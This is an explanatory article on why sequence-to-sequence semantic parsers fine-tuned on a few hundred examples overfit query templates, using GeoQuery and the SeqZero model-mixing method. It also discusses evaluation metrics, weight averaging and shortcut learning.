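# Why sequence-to-sequence models fine-tuned on few examples overfit query templates and fail on new combinations

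## What is a semantic parser asked to do with a new query?

Semantic parsing translates a natural-language utterance into a formal query or program that a machine can execute. Voice assistants use it to turn spoken requests into commands, and database interfaces use it to let people look things up without knowing a query language. The output is often a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases, and sometimes an expression in a logical notation.

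In the early 2020s, a common way to build a parser from little data was to fine-tune a language model, pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text, on a few hundred questions paired with their correct programs. Such a parser can do well on questions close to its training examples but fail on a question that combines the same parts in a new way. Small training sets tend to repeat a few query shapes many times, and the model can learn to associate a certain wording with a certain shape.

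### One question and its template

GeoQuery, a collection from 1996 of some 880 questions about US geography, contains the question "what is the population of utah". Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *SEQZERO*, print its reference program:

`SELECT state.population FROM state WHERE state.state_name = "utah"`

The FROM clause names the table to search, the WHERE clause selects the row for Utah, and the SELECT clause names the column to return. The question doesn't name a table, so the parser has to infer from "utah" that Utah is a state, and then choose the table of states. The word "population" isn't enough to identify the table, because the table of cities also has a population column.

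Replacing "utah" with a placeholder such as `state_name0` leaves the program template. "What is the population of ohio" and "how many people live in texas" have the same template, despite their different wording. Templates repeat often. In *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018) counted 877 questions in GeoQuery but only 246 distinct queries once placeholders replaced the names. When they also removed the table and column names, 98 patterns remained, and the most common covered 327 questions.

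Researchers differ in how much of a query they strip away to get its template. *Improving Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Oren, Herzig and colleagues, 2020) follows Finegan-Dollak and colleagues in replacing only the names of particular things, such as rivers and states. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also masks tables and columns. A query for the population of a state and a query for the population of a city therefore have different templates under the first method but the same template under the second. So a result about "unseen templates" may involve structures that were not in the training data, or structures that were there but with different tables.

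### How the model writes a program

Older parsers depended on hand-made lexicons and rules for each domain. Dong and Lapata (2016), in *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention*, instead treated the task as a kind of machine translation and used a sequence-to-sequence model. Its encoder turns the question into vectors of numbers, and its decoder writes the program from left to right, one token (a word, a symbol or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and what it has written so far, and adds one token to the output. It stops when it produces a special end-of-sequence token.

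If $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the program $y$, the probability of the whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Trying every possible program is impractical, so the parser searches only some of them. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, while beam search keeps several partial programs at each step and returns the best program at the end. In the Utah query, the token after `SELECT` is the name of a table. A greedy decoder that writes `city` there cannot go back, and every later token is conditioned on that choice, so `FROM city` is the likely continuation.

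BART and T5, the pretrained models that come up most often in this literature, both have this two-part design. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) corrupted text by masking spans of words and shuffling sentences, then trained the model to restore the original. T5, introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), was trained in a similar way, by filling in the 15% of tokens removed from the text. Both models are small by 2026 standards. The large version of BART has about 458 million parameters, and the baseline in the T5 experiments has about 220 million.

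Fine-tuning continues the training on question-program pairs. For a training set $D$, it adjusts the model's weights to reduce

$$-\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x),$$

which is the same as raising the probability of the reference programs. During this training the decoder receives the correct preceding tokens, not its own guesses, a procedure with the name of teacher forcing. The product makes for a demanding target. If a model gives each token of a twenty-token program a probability of 0.95, the program as a whole gets only about 0.36. Training therefore keeps pushing on tokens that are already likely. It often does so over many passes: Rongali, Arkoudas and colleagues (2022), in *Training Naturalized Semantic Parsers with Very Little Data*, ran their baseline BART parsers through the same few dozen examples between 100 and 1,000 times.

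The quantity above depends only on how probable the model makes the reference tokens, whatever the reason. A model can make `state` likely after SELECT because the question names a state, or because it contains a phrase that happened to accompany state queries in the training set. The second reason relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but does not follow from the meaning of the question and breaks on new queries. Yang and colleagues report one from GeoQuery, where questions of the form "how many people live in" some place always went with the table of cities in their training examples, though the same question can be asked about states.

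### What "few-shot" means, and why examples are few

The term "few-shot" covers two procedures. Few-shot fine-tuning updates the model's weights using a small labelled set, while in-context learning puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. In *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers*, Shin, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried both with the same 200 labelled examples. They prompted GPT-3 with up to 20 selected examples at a time and fine-tuned BART on all 200.

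"Few" also covers a wide range. Rongali and colleagues worked with 16 to 200 labelled examples. Yang and colleagues used 536 pairs from GeoQuery, along with subsets of 50 and 150, and 1,050 pairs from a set of shopping searches. The number of examples matters a good deal within this range. On a dataset of pizza orders, a BART parser interpreted 87% of orders correctly after training on 348 examples, 58% after training on 48, and 17% after training on 16.

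A company can easily collect questions by recording what its users ask, but the matching programs are harder to get, because whoever writes the SQL has to know both the language and how the database stores its facts. Pretraining doesn't fully make up for the shortage of programs because, as Shin and colleagues point out, many parsers use a query notation made for one task, which rarely appears on the web.

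*Beyond I.I.D* (Gu, Sadler and colleagues, 2020) describes the labour of building a set of questions over Freebase, a large public database of general facts. A graduate student checked each logical form and rejected those that no real user would plausibly ask about. A student then wrote a question for each remaining form, and another student verified it. Crowd workers reworded the questions for ten cents apiece. In a later check of 100 student-written questions, three still did not match the meaning of their logical forms. The finished set has 64,331 questions, but they come from 4,969 logical forms that the students processed by hand. The rest of the variety comes from new wordings and new names.

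Finegan-Dollak and colleagues did something similar with university students' questions about courses, where 4,570 questions correspond to 211 distinct queries. This makes sensible use of an expert's time, but it is also one reason the same templates recur so often in training data.

Even a patient team probably could not label every kind of question for a large database. The part of Freebase that Gu and colleagues used has 6,265 relations, such as the one that links a film to its producer. Chaining two relations gives about 39 million ordered pairs. Most of these make no sense as questions, but those that do are still far too many to annotate, and there are also questions with three or four relations. Gu and colleagues also considered labelling users' questions as they arrive, but objected that the system would keep failing users on each new kind of question until examples of it were labelled.

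### Three ways for a question to be new

Suppose the training set contains "what is the population of utah" and a user asks for the population of Ohio. Only the name is new, so the parser does not need to build a new query template. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues describe this task as classification plus slot-filling, in which the parser chooses a known template and copies the right words from the question into its slots. They built a simple system that does only this and cannot produce a template absent from its training set. It correctly answered 57% of the questions in GeoQuery's standard test set, against 63% for a sequence-to-sequence model with attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder use individual words of the question. Filling the slots can be difficult because some names are ambiguous, for example between a city and an airport. When the researchers replaced the names with typed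 placeholders beforehand, the attention model's accuracy rose to 73%.

Suppose a user asks for the population of the capital of Utah. The program might look up Utah's capital in the table of states and pass the result to a query on the table of cities. If the training examples include finding a capital, finding a city's population and, in some other question, nesting one query inside another, then only the arrangement of these parts is new. Handling such a case correctly is called compositional generalisation. Oren and colleagues use nearly the same example, with the capital of France and the population of Spain as the known questions. In a simpler example from Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, a system that has learned from "What courses does Professor Smith teach?" and "What courses meet on Fridays?" should be able to handle a question about which of Professor Smith's courses meet on Fridays.

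A third user asks how long a river is, but no program in the training examples uses the column for river length. The examples therefore don't link the word "long" to that column, and the parser must get the link from elsewhere, such as pretraining or a list of the database's columns supplied with the question. Gu and colleagues call this zero-shot generalisation.

They also state the distinctions formally. Let $S_{train}$ be the set of schema items (relations, classes and functions) that occur in the training programs, and let $S_q$ be the set that a question $q$ needs. Names of individual people or places do not count as schema items.

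- If $S_q$ lies within $S_{train}$ and the question comes from the same distribution as the training data, the test is of ordinary, in-distribution generalisation.
- If $S_q$ lies within $S_{train}$ but the specific logical form does not occur in training, the test is compositional.
- If $S_q$ contains at least one item outside $S_{train}$, the test is zero-shot.

Only the question about the capital's population therefore tests compositional generalisation. The parser can answer the Ohio question correctly from a stored template, and it may get the river question wrong because it lacks a symbol rather than because it can't combine symbols.

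Under the formal definition, whether a question is new depends on the training set and has little to do with how complicated the question looks. Yang and colleagues split GeoQuery so that no template appeared in both the training and test data. The test set included a very simple question, "What is the population of utah", whose template was therefore new to the model. Their fine-tuned BART produced a query that looked for Utah among the cities.

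The question is older than neural parsers. In *Connectionism and cognitive architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that language ability is systematic, meaning that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A person with a phrase book, by contrast, can know one entry and not the next. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks, which learn by association, could explain this systematicity. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the sequence-to-sequence networks of their day, none of them pretrained, by having them translate short commands into actions. The best network got 99.8% of randomly held-out commands right, but no network exceeded 1.2% on combinations such as "jump twice" after seeing "jump" only on its own.

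### Deciding whether an answer is right

Most experiments on GeoQuery use exact match to score a parser, which is the share of test questions for which the predicted program is identical to the reference. A program with one wrong token counts as wrong, so a query with the right structure but the wrong table gets no credit.

Exact match can be too strict, because SQL often allows several ways to write the same request. In Finegan-Dollak and colleagues' results, one question asked for the most populous state bordering Pennsylvania. The reference query sorted the states by population and kept the top one, while the parser's query computed the largest population and then selected the state that had it. Exact match counted this as an error. To reduce such mismatches, they had already put the queries into a standard form, with columns, tables and conditions in alphabetical order. For pizza orders,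 Rongali and colleagues used a variant of exact match that ignores the order of parts when it doesn't affect the meaning.

The main alternative to exact match is execution accuracy, also called denotation accuracy, which runs both programs and compares their results. It accepts any correct formulation, but it also accepts some incorrect ones, which *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) classes as false positives. For example, on a table of US states, queries for the largest state and the least densely populated state both return Alaska. If a parser confused the two, execution accuracy would still count its query as correct, but exact match would not.

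## What goes wrong when a pretrained model is fine-tuned on a few hundred queries?

The query that looks for Utah among the cities came from a BART model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 536 examples. They attribute such errors to the small number of examples, which makes the model pick up accidental patterns in the data and lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

They then built SeqZero, a parser that tests this explanation. It uses BART with its pretrained weights unchanged to help make the choices that the fine-tuned model most often gets wrong. If pretraining had already supplied what the parser needed and fine-tuning had overridden it, adding the pretrained model should raise accuracy on new templates.

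### Two datasets with some templates held back

For GeoQuery, Yang and colleagues used the template split of Finegan-Dollak and colleagues, who randomly assigned each template, with all its questions, to the training, development or test set. The test set has 182 examples, and the development set, which researchers use to choose settings, has 159. The training set covers 158 templates, with an average of 3.4 examples each.

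They built the other dataset, EcommerceQuery, from searches that users had typed into a shopping website. They produced the SQL with text-matching patterns and hand-written rules, then checked every pair by hand. Each query matches some text against the products and may add conditions on price, size, delivery or subscription.

Yang and colleagues deliberately left some templates out of the training data. The 1,050 training examples include the conditions `Price <` and `Size >`, but never `Price >`, `Size =` or `Subscribe =`. Most of the 353 development examples and 355 test examples contain one of these three missing conditions. A parser that handled comparison signs independently of attributes could build `Price >` from parts that appear in the training data. Yang and colleagues also expect a good parser to generalize from `Delivery =` to `Subscribe =`, but if no training program mentions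 subscription, Gu and colleagues' definition would class that test as zero-shot rather than compositional.

### Wrong tables and reversed conditions

For "what is the population of utah", the fine-tuned BART wrote:

`SELECT city.population FROM city WHERE city.city_name = "utah"`

This is a valid query on the wrong table.

Yang and colleagues blame the link in the training examples between "how many people live in" and the table of cities. The split helps explain that link, because it put every question with the template for a named state's population in the test set, however the question was worded. The training set therefore had no plain questions about a state's population, but still had similar questions about cities.

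By their count, a wrong table name in the FROM clause accounts for about 75% of the errors of BART-base, the smaller version of the model. Their other figures are consistent with this. BART-base answered 81 of the 182 test questions correctly (44.5%) and got 101 wrong. A BART-base model that they fine-tuned to write only the FROM clause was 58.2% accurate, so it made 76 errors, which is 75% of 101. The match is partly luck, since the two figures come from separately trained models, but it makes the claim credible. It doesn't establish the cause of each error. A model can choose a wrong table without any misleading phrase in the training data, for instance because it has learned too little about the database.

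Models without pretraining also tended to fall back on known queries. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found that a sequence-to-sequence parser gave 126 wrong answers on their GeoQuery template split. In 84 of them, the parser had reproduced another query from the dataset, except for the names.

On EcommerceQuery, the error can reverse the meaning of a request. For "petrol trimmer over 100 dollar", BART wrote the condition `Price < 100`. The correct condition was `Price > 100`, but the training programs use `>` with size and never with price. Another search, "mi4 64 gb mobile phone", needed the condition `Size = 64 gb`. Both BART and SeqZero left "64 gb" in the text to match and wrote no size condition.

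Using BART-large instead of the smaller BART-base raised accuracy on GeoQuery from 44.5% to 72.5%, but on EcommerceQuery only from 37.5% to 37.7%, a difference of one question. Yang and colleagues don't say exactly how many of the shopping searches need a missing condition, but most do, so a score below 40% is about what one would expect from a parser that gets nearly all of those wrong.

Some of these errors would occur on familiar templates too, but Yang and colleagues don't report the random-split scores that would show how many. For a rough comparison, *Unlocking Compositional Generalization in Pre-trained Models Using Intermediate Representations* (2021) reports 80.6% for T5-base on a random split of GeoQuery, far above BART-base's 44.5% on new templates, though the models differ.

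A closer comparison uses FunQL, a notation that nests functions, as in `population_1(largest(city(...)))`. *Compositional Generalisation with Structured Reordering and Fertility Layers* (2022) reports that BART-base reaches an execution accuracy of 87.1% on a random split and 67.0% on a template split. *SUBS* (Yang, Zhang and Yang, 2022) reports exact-match scores for BART-large of 91% on a random split and 85% on a template split. The base model therefore scores 20 points lower on new templates, and the large one 6 points lower. Both models did much better on new templates in FunQL than in SQL. FunQL has no FROM clause, so the most common SQL error has no exact counterpart there, but the splits also differ, and the scoring differs for BART-base.

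### Writing the query clause by clause

SeqZero divides a query into its clauses and writes them in a fixed order. On GeoQuery, the order is FROM, SELECT, WHERE, GROUP BY and ORDER BY, so the parser has to settle on a table before anything else. It repeats three steps for each clause:

1. The parser gives BART the question, the clauses it has already written and a short English prompt. The prompt for the FROM clause is "the sentence talks about".
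2. BART completes the prompt with a value, such as the name of a table. If the query doesn't need the clause, the value is "None".
3. Fixed rules turn the completed prompt into SQL.

The rules join the clauses into one query at the end. EcommerceQuery needs only two parts, the text to match and the conditions. SeqZero produces them separately because they depend little on each other.

SeqZero's prompts bring the task closer to the ordinary text BART was pretrained on. An older method, semantic parsing via paraphrasing, serves a similar purpose. The model rewrites the whole question as a sentence in a controlled form of English, which a grammar then converts into a query. When Yang and colleagues tried this with BART-large on GeoQuery, accuracy fell from 72.5% to 66.5%. They attribute the drop to the length and complexity of the controlled sentences, whereas SeqZero's prompts need only short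 completions.

Short completions also make it possible to use BART without fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues call this the zero-shot model because it has been given no labelled examples, but "untuned model" avoids confusion with Gu and colleagues' zero-shot questions. Without constraints, the untuned model could continue a prompt with almost any English text, so SeqZero gives it a list of candidate values gathered from the SQL grammar, the database's tables and columns, the question and the training data. At each step, the model can only choose a token that continues one of the candidates.

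### Mixing the two models

Let $x$ stand for everything the model has to go on at a given step: the question, the earlier clauses, the prompt and the part of the value already written. Let $V(x)$ be the set of allowed tokens, and $P_0(w \mid x)$ the probability that the untuned model gives to token $w$. SeqZero sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one:

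$$P_{\text{untuned}}(w \mid x) = \frac{P_0(w \mid x)}{\sum_{w' \in V(x)} P_0(w' \mid x)} \quad \text{for } w \in V(x)$$

It then takes a weighted average of this and the fine-tuned model's probability:

$$P(w \mid x) = \gamma \, P_{\text{tuned}}(w \mid x) + (1-\gamma) \, P_{\text{untuned}}(w \mid x)$$

The weight $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours the fine-tuned model.

The rescaling matters because the untuned model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, whereas the fine-tuned model puts nearly all of it on allowed tokens. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that for the Utah question the fine-tuned model gives `city` 0.6 and `state` 0.4. The untuned model gives `state` 0.008 and `city` 0.002, and the remaining 0.99 goes to words that can't appear there. It rates `state` four times as likely as `city`, but with equal weights and no rescaling,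 `city` still wins:

- `city`: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.301
- `state`: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.204

Rescaling turns the untuned model's 0.008 and 0.002 into 0.8 and 0.2, and the result changes:

- `city`: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4
- `state`: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6

With two candidates and equal weights, the mixture picks the candidate preferred by the model with the larger gap between its two probabilities. If the fine-tuned model had given `city` 0.95 and `state` 0.05, its gap of 0.9 would have exceeded the untuned model's 0.6, and the parser would still have treated Utah as a city. The method can correct a mistaken preference in the fine-tuned model, but correcting a very strong one requires a lower $\gamma$.

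SeqZero combines the untuned and fine-tuned models for only some parts of a query. In the code that Yang and colleagues published, the untuned model contributes to the FROM clause on GeoQuery and to the conditions on EcommerceQuery. Fine-tuned models alone generate all the other parts.

### What the untuned model added

The most direct evidence for the diagnosis comes from the FROM clause on GeoQuery. On new templates, BART-base got 67.0% of these clauses right without fine-tuning, using a prompt and a list of candidates, but only 58.2% after fine-tuning on 536 labelled examples. The list probably explains little of the difference, because the fine-tuned model rarely produces tokens outside the allowed set.

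For BART-large the order was reversed, with 84.1% after fine-tuning and 78.0% without. So fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can do more good than harm, even for this clause. But the large models did not all fail on the same questions, and the mixture reached 88.5%, with 21 wrong FROM clauses instead of 29.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected the untuned model. Replacing "the sentence talks about" with "the answer can be obtained from" lowered its accuracy on the FROM clause from 78.0% to 65.9%, while the fine-tuned model lost less than three points. On the shopping searches, the untuned model had to supply an attribute and a comparison sign, and its accuracy was 51.1% after "the condition is:", 39.2% after "the sentence requires" and 21.1% after "where".

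The table gives exact-match scores for whole queries. The LSTM is an older kind of network without pretraining.

| Parser | GeoQuery | EcommerceQuery |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.0 | 9.3 |
| BART-base | 44.5 | 37.5 |
| SeqZero with BART-base | 50.0 | 42.5 |
| BART-large | 72.5 | 37.7 |
| SeqZero with BART-large | 74.7 | 46.2 |
| The same, without clause prompts | 74.2 | 44.5 |
| The same, without the untuned model | 71.4 | 37.7 |

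With BART-large, SeqZero gets four more of GeoQuery's 182 questions right, too few to rule out chance. On EcommerceQuery it gets 30 more right out of 355. One query it corrected was the one for a petrol trimmer, where it wrote `Price > 100`. The gain is larger where the researchers had removed specific conditions from training, as one would expect if the untuned model counteracts gaps in the examples.

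The last two rows show how SeqZero performs when one of its two components is removed. Without the untuned model, the clause-by-clause parser did no better than plain BART-large on EcommerceQuery and slightly worse on GeoQuery. Without the clause prompts, but with the untuned model, the parser answered one fewer question correctly on GeoQuery and six fewer on EcommerceQuery than the full SeqZero. Most of the improvement therefore comes from mixing in the untuned model. Yang and colleagues consider the clause prompts necessary because the prompts make it easier to find wording that suits the untuned model, but these results show only a modest benefit.

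On GeoQuery, the mixture produced eight more correct FROM clauses than the fine-tuned model alone but only six more correct queries, because of new errors in later clauses. When given the correct earlier clauses, fine-tuned BART correctly generated 87.9% of SELECT clauses and 92.3% of WHERE clauses.

### Choosing prompts and weights on new templates

Yang and colleagues wrote 20 sets of prompts and kept the one that worked best with the untuned model on the development set. They also used the development set to choose $\gamma$ and to decide when to stop training.

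Tuning on the development questions makes the test easier than it looks, because they are not drawn from the training distribution. On GeoQuery, the 159 development questions have templates that are absent from training, so tuning could favour settings that work on new templates in general. On EcommerceQuery, the conditions missing from training, including `Price >`, appear in both the development and test sets. A company that had 353 labelled searches with these conditions could train on them. Plain BART's training settings were tuned on the same questions, but it has no prompt or mixing weight to adjust, so the comparison somewhat favours SeqZero.

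Combining a fine-tuned model with its untuned original began in image recognition, where choosing settings had raised a similar problem. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) worked mainly with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They found that small changes in the training settings could greatly alter a fine-tuned model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images, and that they could not identify the best settings from accuracy on familiar images. They recommend weighting the two models equally when nothing is known about the new data. Using equal weights in SeqZero, with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.5, would have been a stricter test of the diagnosis.

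The mixture's effect on familiar templates is also unclear. Yang and colleagues say that it maintains accuracy on them, but both of their test sets come from splits with templates held back. Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, found that in image recognition, a mixture tuned for unfamiliar images lost accuracy on familiar ones, and vice versa. They avoided this trade-off by setting the weight separately for each image. The more an image resembled training images that the untuned model had misclassified, the more weight they gave to the fine-tuned model. Compared with fixed mixtures, this raised accuracy by 1.5 to 2 points on unfamiliar variants of ImageNet, a standard image collection, without lowering it on ImageNet itself.

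On the FROM clause, Yang and colleagues chose one of the two models for each question instead of averaging. The choice depended on how far the untuned model's most probable token was ahead of the next. This method scored 88.5%, the same as the mixture.

### Averaging weights instead of predictions

Wortsman and colleagues did not average the two models' predictions. They averaged the weights, producing a single model that costs no more to run than either of the originals. If $\theta_0$ are the weights before fine-tuning and $\theta_1$ the weights after it, the combined model has the weights

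$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

On five unfamiliar variants of ImageNet, this raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods.

Yang and colleagues tried weight averaging with BART, and it worked less well than mixing predictions. They attribute this to the scale problem that rescaling solves. The untuned model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, so its weights contribute little to the choice between the few allowed tokens. Weight averaging has no step where this can be corrected.

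Later work shows that averaging fine-tuned weights with pretrained weights can succeed with language models. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to follow instructions. GPT-4 scored the models' answers to 80 questions on a scale from 1 to 10. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 5.68, 6.57 and 6.52. Penalizing large weights during training raised the scores to 5.84, 6.81 and 6.59, and then averaging the resulting weights with the pretrained weights raised them further, to 5.96, 7.10 and 6.83. So the pretrained weights helped even on the task the models were fine-tuned for.

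Hao and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model based on linear regression. In it, the pretrained model makes errors because it lacks information about the task, while the fine-tuned model makes errors because it fits noise in its training data. Averaging their weights can reduce the total error by balancing the two kinds. This explanation fits Yang and colleagues' diagnosis, although the questions did not test new combinations of known parts. Weight averaging may also work better for answers in ordinary English than for SQL, because a pretrained model already gives English answers a reasonable probability.

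### Did repeated templates make the parser worse?

If fine-tuning teaches a model to associate particular wordings with templates, more examples of the same templates could strengthen that association. Yang and colleagues tested this on GeoQuery by training BART-large on smaller sets of 50 and 150 examples in which no template occurred twice. The numbers in brackets are correct answers out of 182, calculated from the percentages.

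| Training examples | 50 | 150 | 536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different templates | 50 | 150 | 158 |
| BART | 41.2% (75) | 73.1% (133) | 72.5% (132) |
| SeqZero | 48.9% (89) | 74.2% (135) | 74.7% (136) |
| SeqZero without the untuned model | 31.3% (57) | 73.1% (133) | 71.4% (130) |

As the training set grew from 50 to 150 examples, each new example added a new template, and BART's accuracy rose by 32 points. Increasing the set to 536 examples added only eight more templates, and accuracy fell slightly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models overfit the repeated templates and that the untuned model protected SeqZero from this overfitting.

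The differences are too small to support that conclusion. BART answered one fewer question correctly, and SeqZero answered one more. The parser without the untuned model answered three fewer, but even if exactly three answers changed, all for the worse, that would be like getting the same side on three coin tosses, which happens one time in four.

Repeating the training with different random choices could produce larger differences than these. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) describes fine-tuning BERT, another pretrained model, hundreds of times on each of four tasks, and reports substantially different results when only the random seed changed. The seed is the number that determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights. Yang and colleagues give one score per setting and don't report how much it varies across seeds.

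Their results for each model size also depend on a single pretrained copy of BART. In an experiment in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), the pretraining random seed accounted for 89.9% of the variation in how well models generalised after fine-tuning. A copy of BART-base pretrained on the same text with a different seed might not do worse on the FROM clause after fine-tuning.

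In the size experiment, adding 386 examples, nearly all with templates already in the training set, brought no visible gain on new templates. This is useful for anyone deciding which queries to label, but it doesn't show that repeating templates did harm.

Other experiments on GeoQuery don't show clear harm from repetition either. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues retrained their parsers with only one question per query in the template splits of four datasets, including GeoQuery, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. None of those parsers used a pretrained model like BART. In *SUBS*, BART-large with FunQL output scored 64%, 72%, 79% and 85% on new templates after training on 50, 100, 200 and 519 examples. The paper doesn't say how many templates each training set contained, so the improvement may come from additional templates in the training set rather than more examples of the same ones.

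Extreme repetition of query templates can do clear harm. Oren and colleagues used a dataset of questions about text passages, and 20 of the dataset's 111 templates made up 90% of the data. When they kept at most 20 training examples per template, their best parser's accuracy on new templates rose from 0.8% to 13.2%, averaged over five seeds.

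## Why does fitting the training examples not rule out the shortcut?

Training raises the probability of the reference tokens, and more than one rule can do that equally well. Take an invented training set of three questions:

- "how many people live in chicago", with a query on the table of cities
- "how many people live in boston", with a query on the table of cities
- "what is the capital of ohio", with a query on the table of states

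One rule chooses the table by the type of place, so Chicago and Boston lead to cities and Ohio to states. Another uses the wording, so "how many people live in" leads to cities and "what is the capital of" to states. Both rules give the right table for all three questions, and a model that follows either with full confidence has zero training loss on the table name. The rules give different tables only for a question such as "how many people live in utah".

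Adding "how many people live in dallas", or a hundred more questions like it, still leaves both rules fitting the training examples equally well, because both already predict the answers. Only a question for which the rules predict different answers can make one fit better than the other.

A model may also combine the two cues, the wording and the type of place. Suppose each cue is worth +1 if it points to a city and −1 if it points to a state, and the model multiplies each by a weight and adds the results. Any two weights that sum to 1 fit the three questions exactly. The smallest such weights, measured by the sum of their squares, are 0.5 and 0.5. With these weights, the cues for Utah add up to 0, which favours neither answer. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) describes a related effect in kernel models, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically.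 Because these models favour small, spread-out weights, they rely partly on memorised combinations even when the separate parts would be enough.

### When the training set contains a few counterexamples

Suppose now that the training set has 12 city questions and one state question, all worded "how many people live in". A model that uses only the wording can do no better than give cities a probability of 12/13 and states 1/13. Its average loss on the table name, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

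$$-\tfrac{12}{13}\ln\tfrac{12}{13}-\tfrac{1}{13}\ln\tfrac{1}{13}\approx 0.27.$$

These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. The table compares three such training sets.

| City questions | State questions | Average loss from using wording alone | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.27 | 3.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.39 |

The type rule has zero loss in every row, so switching to it would lower a model's loss per question by the row's average. Repeating the city template shrinks that reduction from 0.69 to 0.27 nats, but it raises the total loss because the loss on the lone state question rises from 0.69 to 2.56 nats. Repetition therefore weakens the pressure to learn the right rule if training runs for a fixed number of steps, since fewer of the steps involve the state question. With a fixed number of passes over the data, the pressure need not be weaker.

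Even zero loss on all 13 questions wouldn't prove that the model had learned the type rule. It could have memorised the one exception.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues studied real counterexamples in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), using models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a training set of 393,000 sentence pairs, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually does follow. Only 727 pairs are clear exceptions, in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the second does not follow. On HANS, a test set built to expose the word-overlap shortcut, pretrained models scored between 62.5% and 77.1%, while a model without pretraining scored 49.9%, no better than guessing.

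The pretrained models had this advantage because of the counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues removed enough pairs with high overlap but no entailment, most of the models' accuracy fell nearly to chance. Removing the same number of random pairs had no such effect. The models also learned the counterexamples late. Accuracy on ordinary test pairs levelled off after about three passes over the data, while accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth.

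So a few exceptions can be enough with longer training. But Yang and colleagues' GeoQuery training set had none for "how many people live in", so training longer would not have given the model any to learn from.

### Underspecification and shortcut learning

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. The model it returns may depend on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed.

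They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the shortcut improves accuracy on the training distribution. For example, one network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may reflect things the doctors knew that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored them could score lower. The Utah example has no such conflict, because choosing the table by the type of place doesn't lower accuracy on the training questions.

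Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different one. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, so its accuracy fell to chance level when the shapes moved.

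By their definition, a shortcut works on new data from the training distribution, while ordinary overfitting already causes errors there. The rule that ties "how many people live in" to cities is a shortcut. It would cause no errors on a test set drawn from Yang and colleagues' training distribution, because that set would contain no questions about states in that wording.

If more than one rule fits the training data, repeated training runs should sometimes produce models that follow different rules. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports fine-tuning BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. Every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy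 ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five separately pretrained copies of BERT, each fine-tuned 20 times. A run's rank on the ordinary test was almost unrelated to its rank on HANS, with a correlation of 0.07. Picking the run with the best ordinary score would therefore be a poor way to avoid the shortcut.

On swapped pairs, even the best of McCoy and colleagues' runs scored only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, so something besides chance biased the runs towards the shortcut. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), earlier work by Lovering and colleagues found that a model's reliance on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature after pretraining and how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. A fixed phrase like "how many people live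 in" is probably easy to extract, whereas using the type rule requires the model to identify what kind of thing Utah is.

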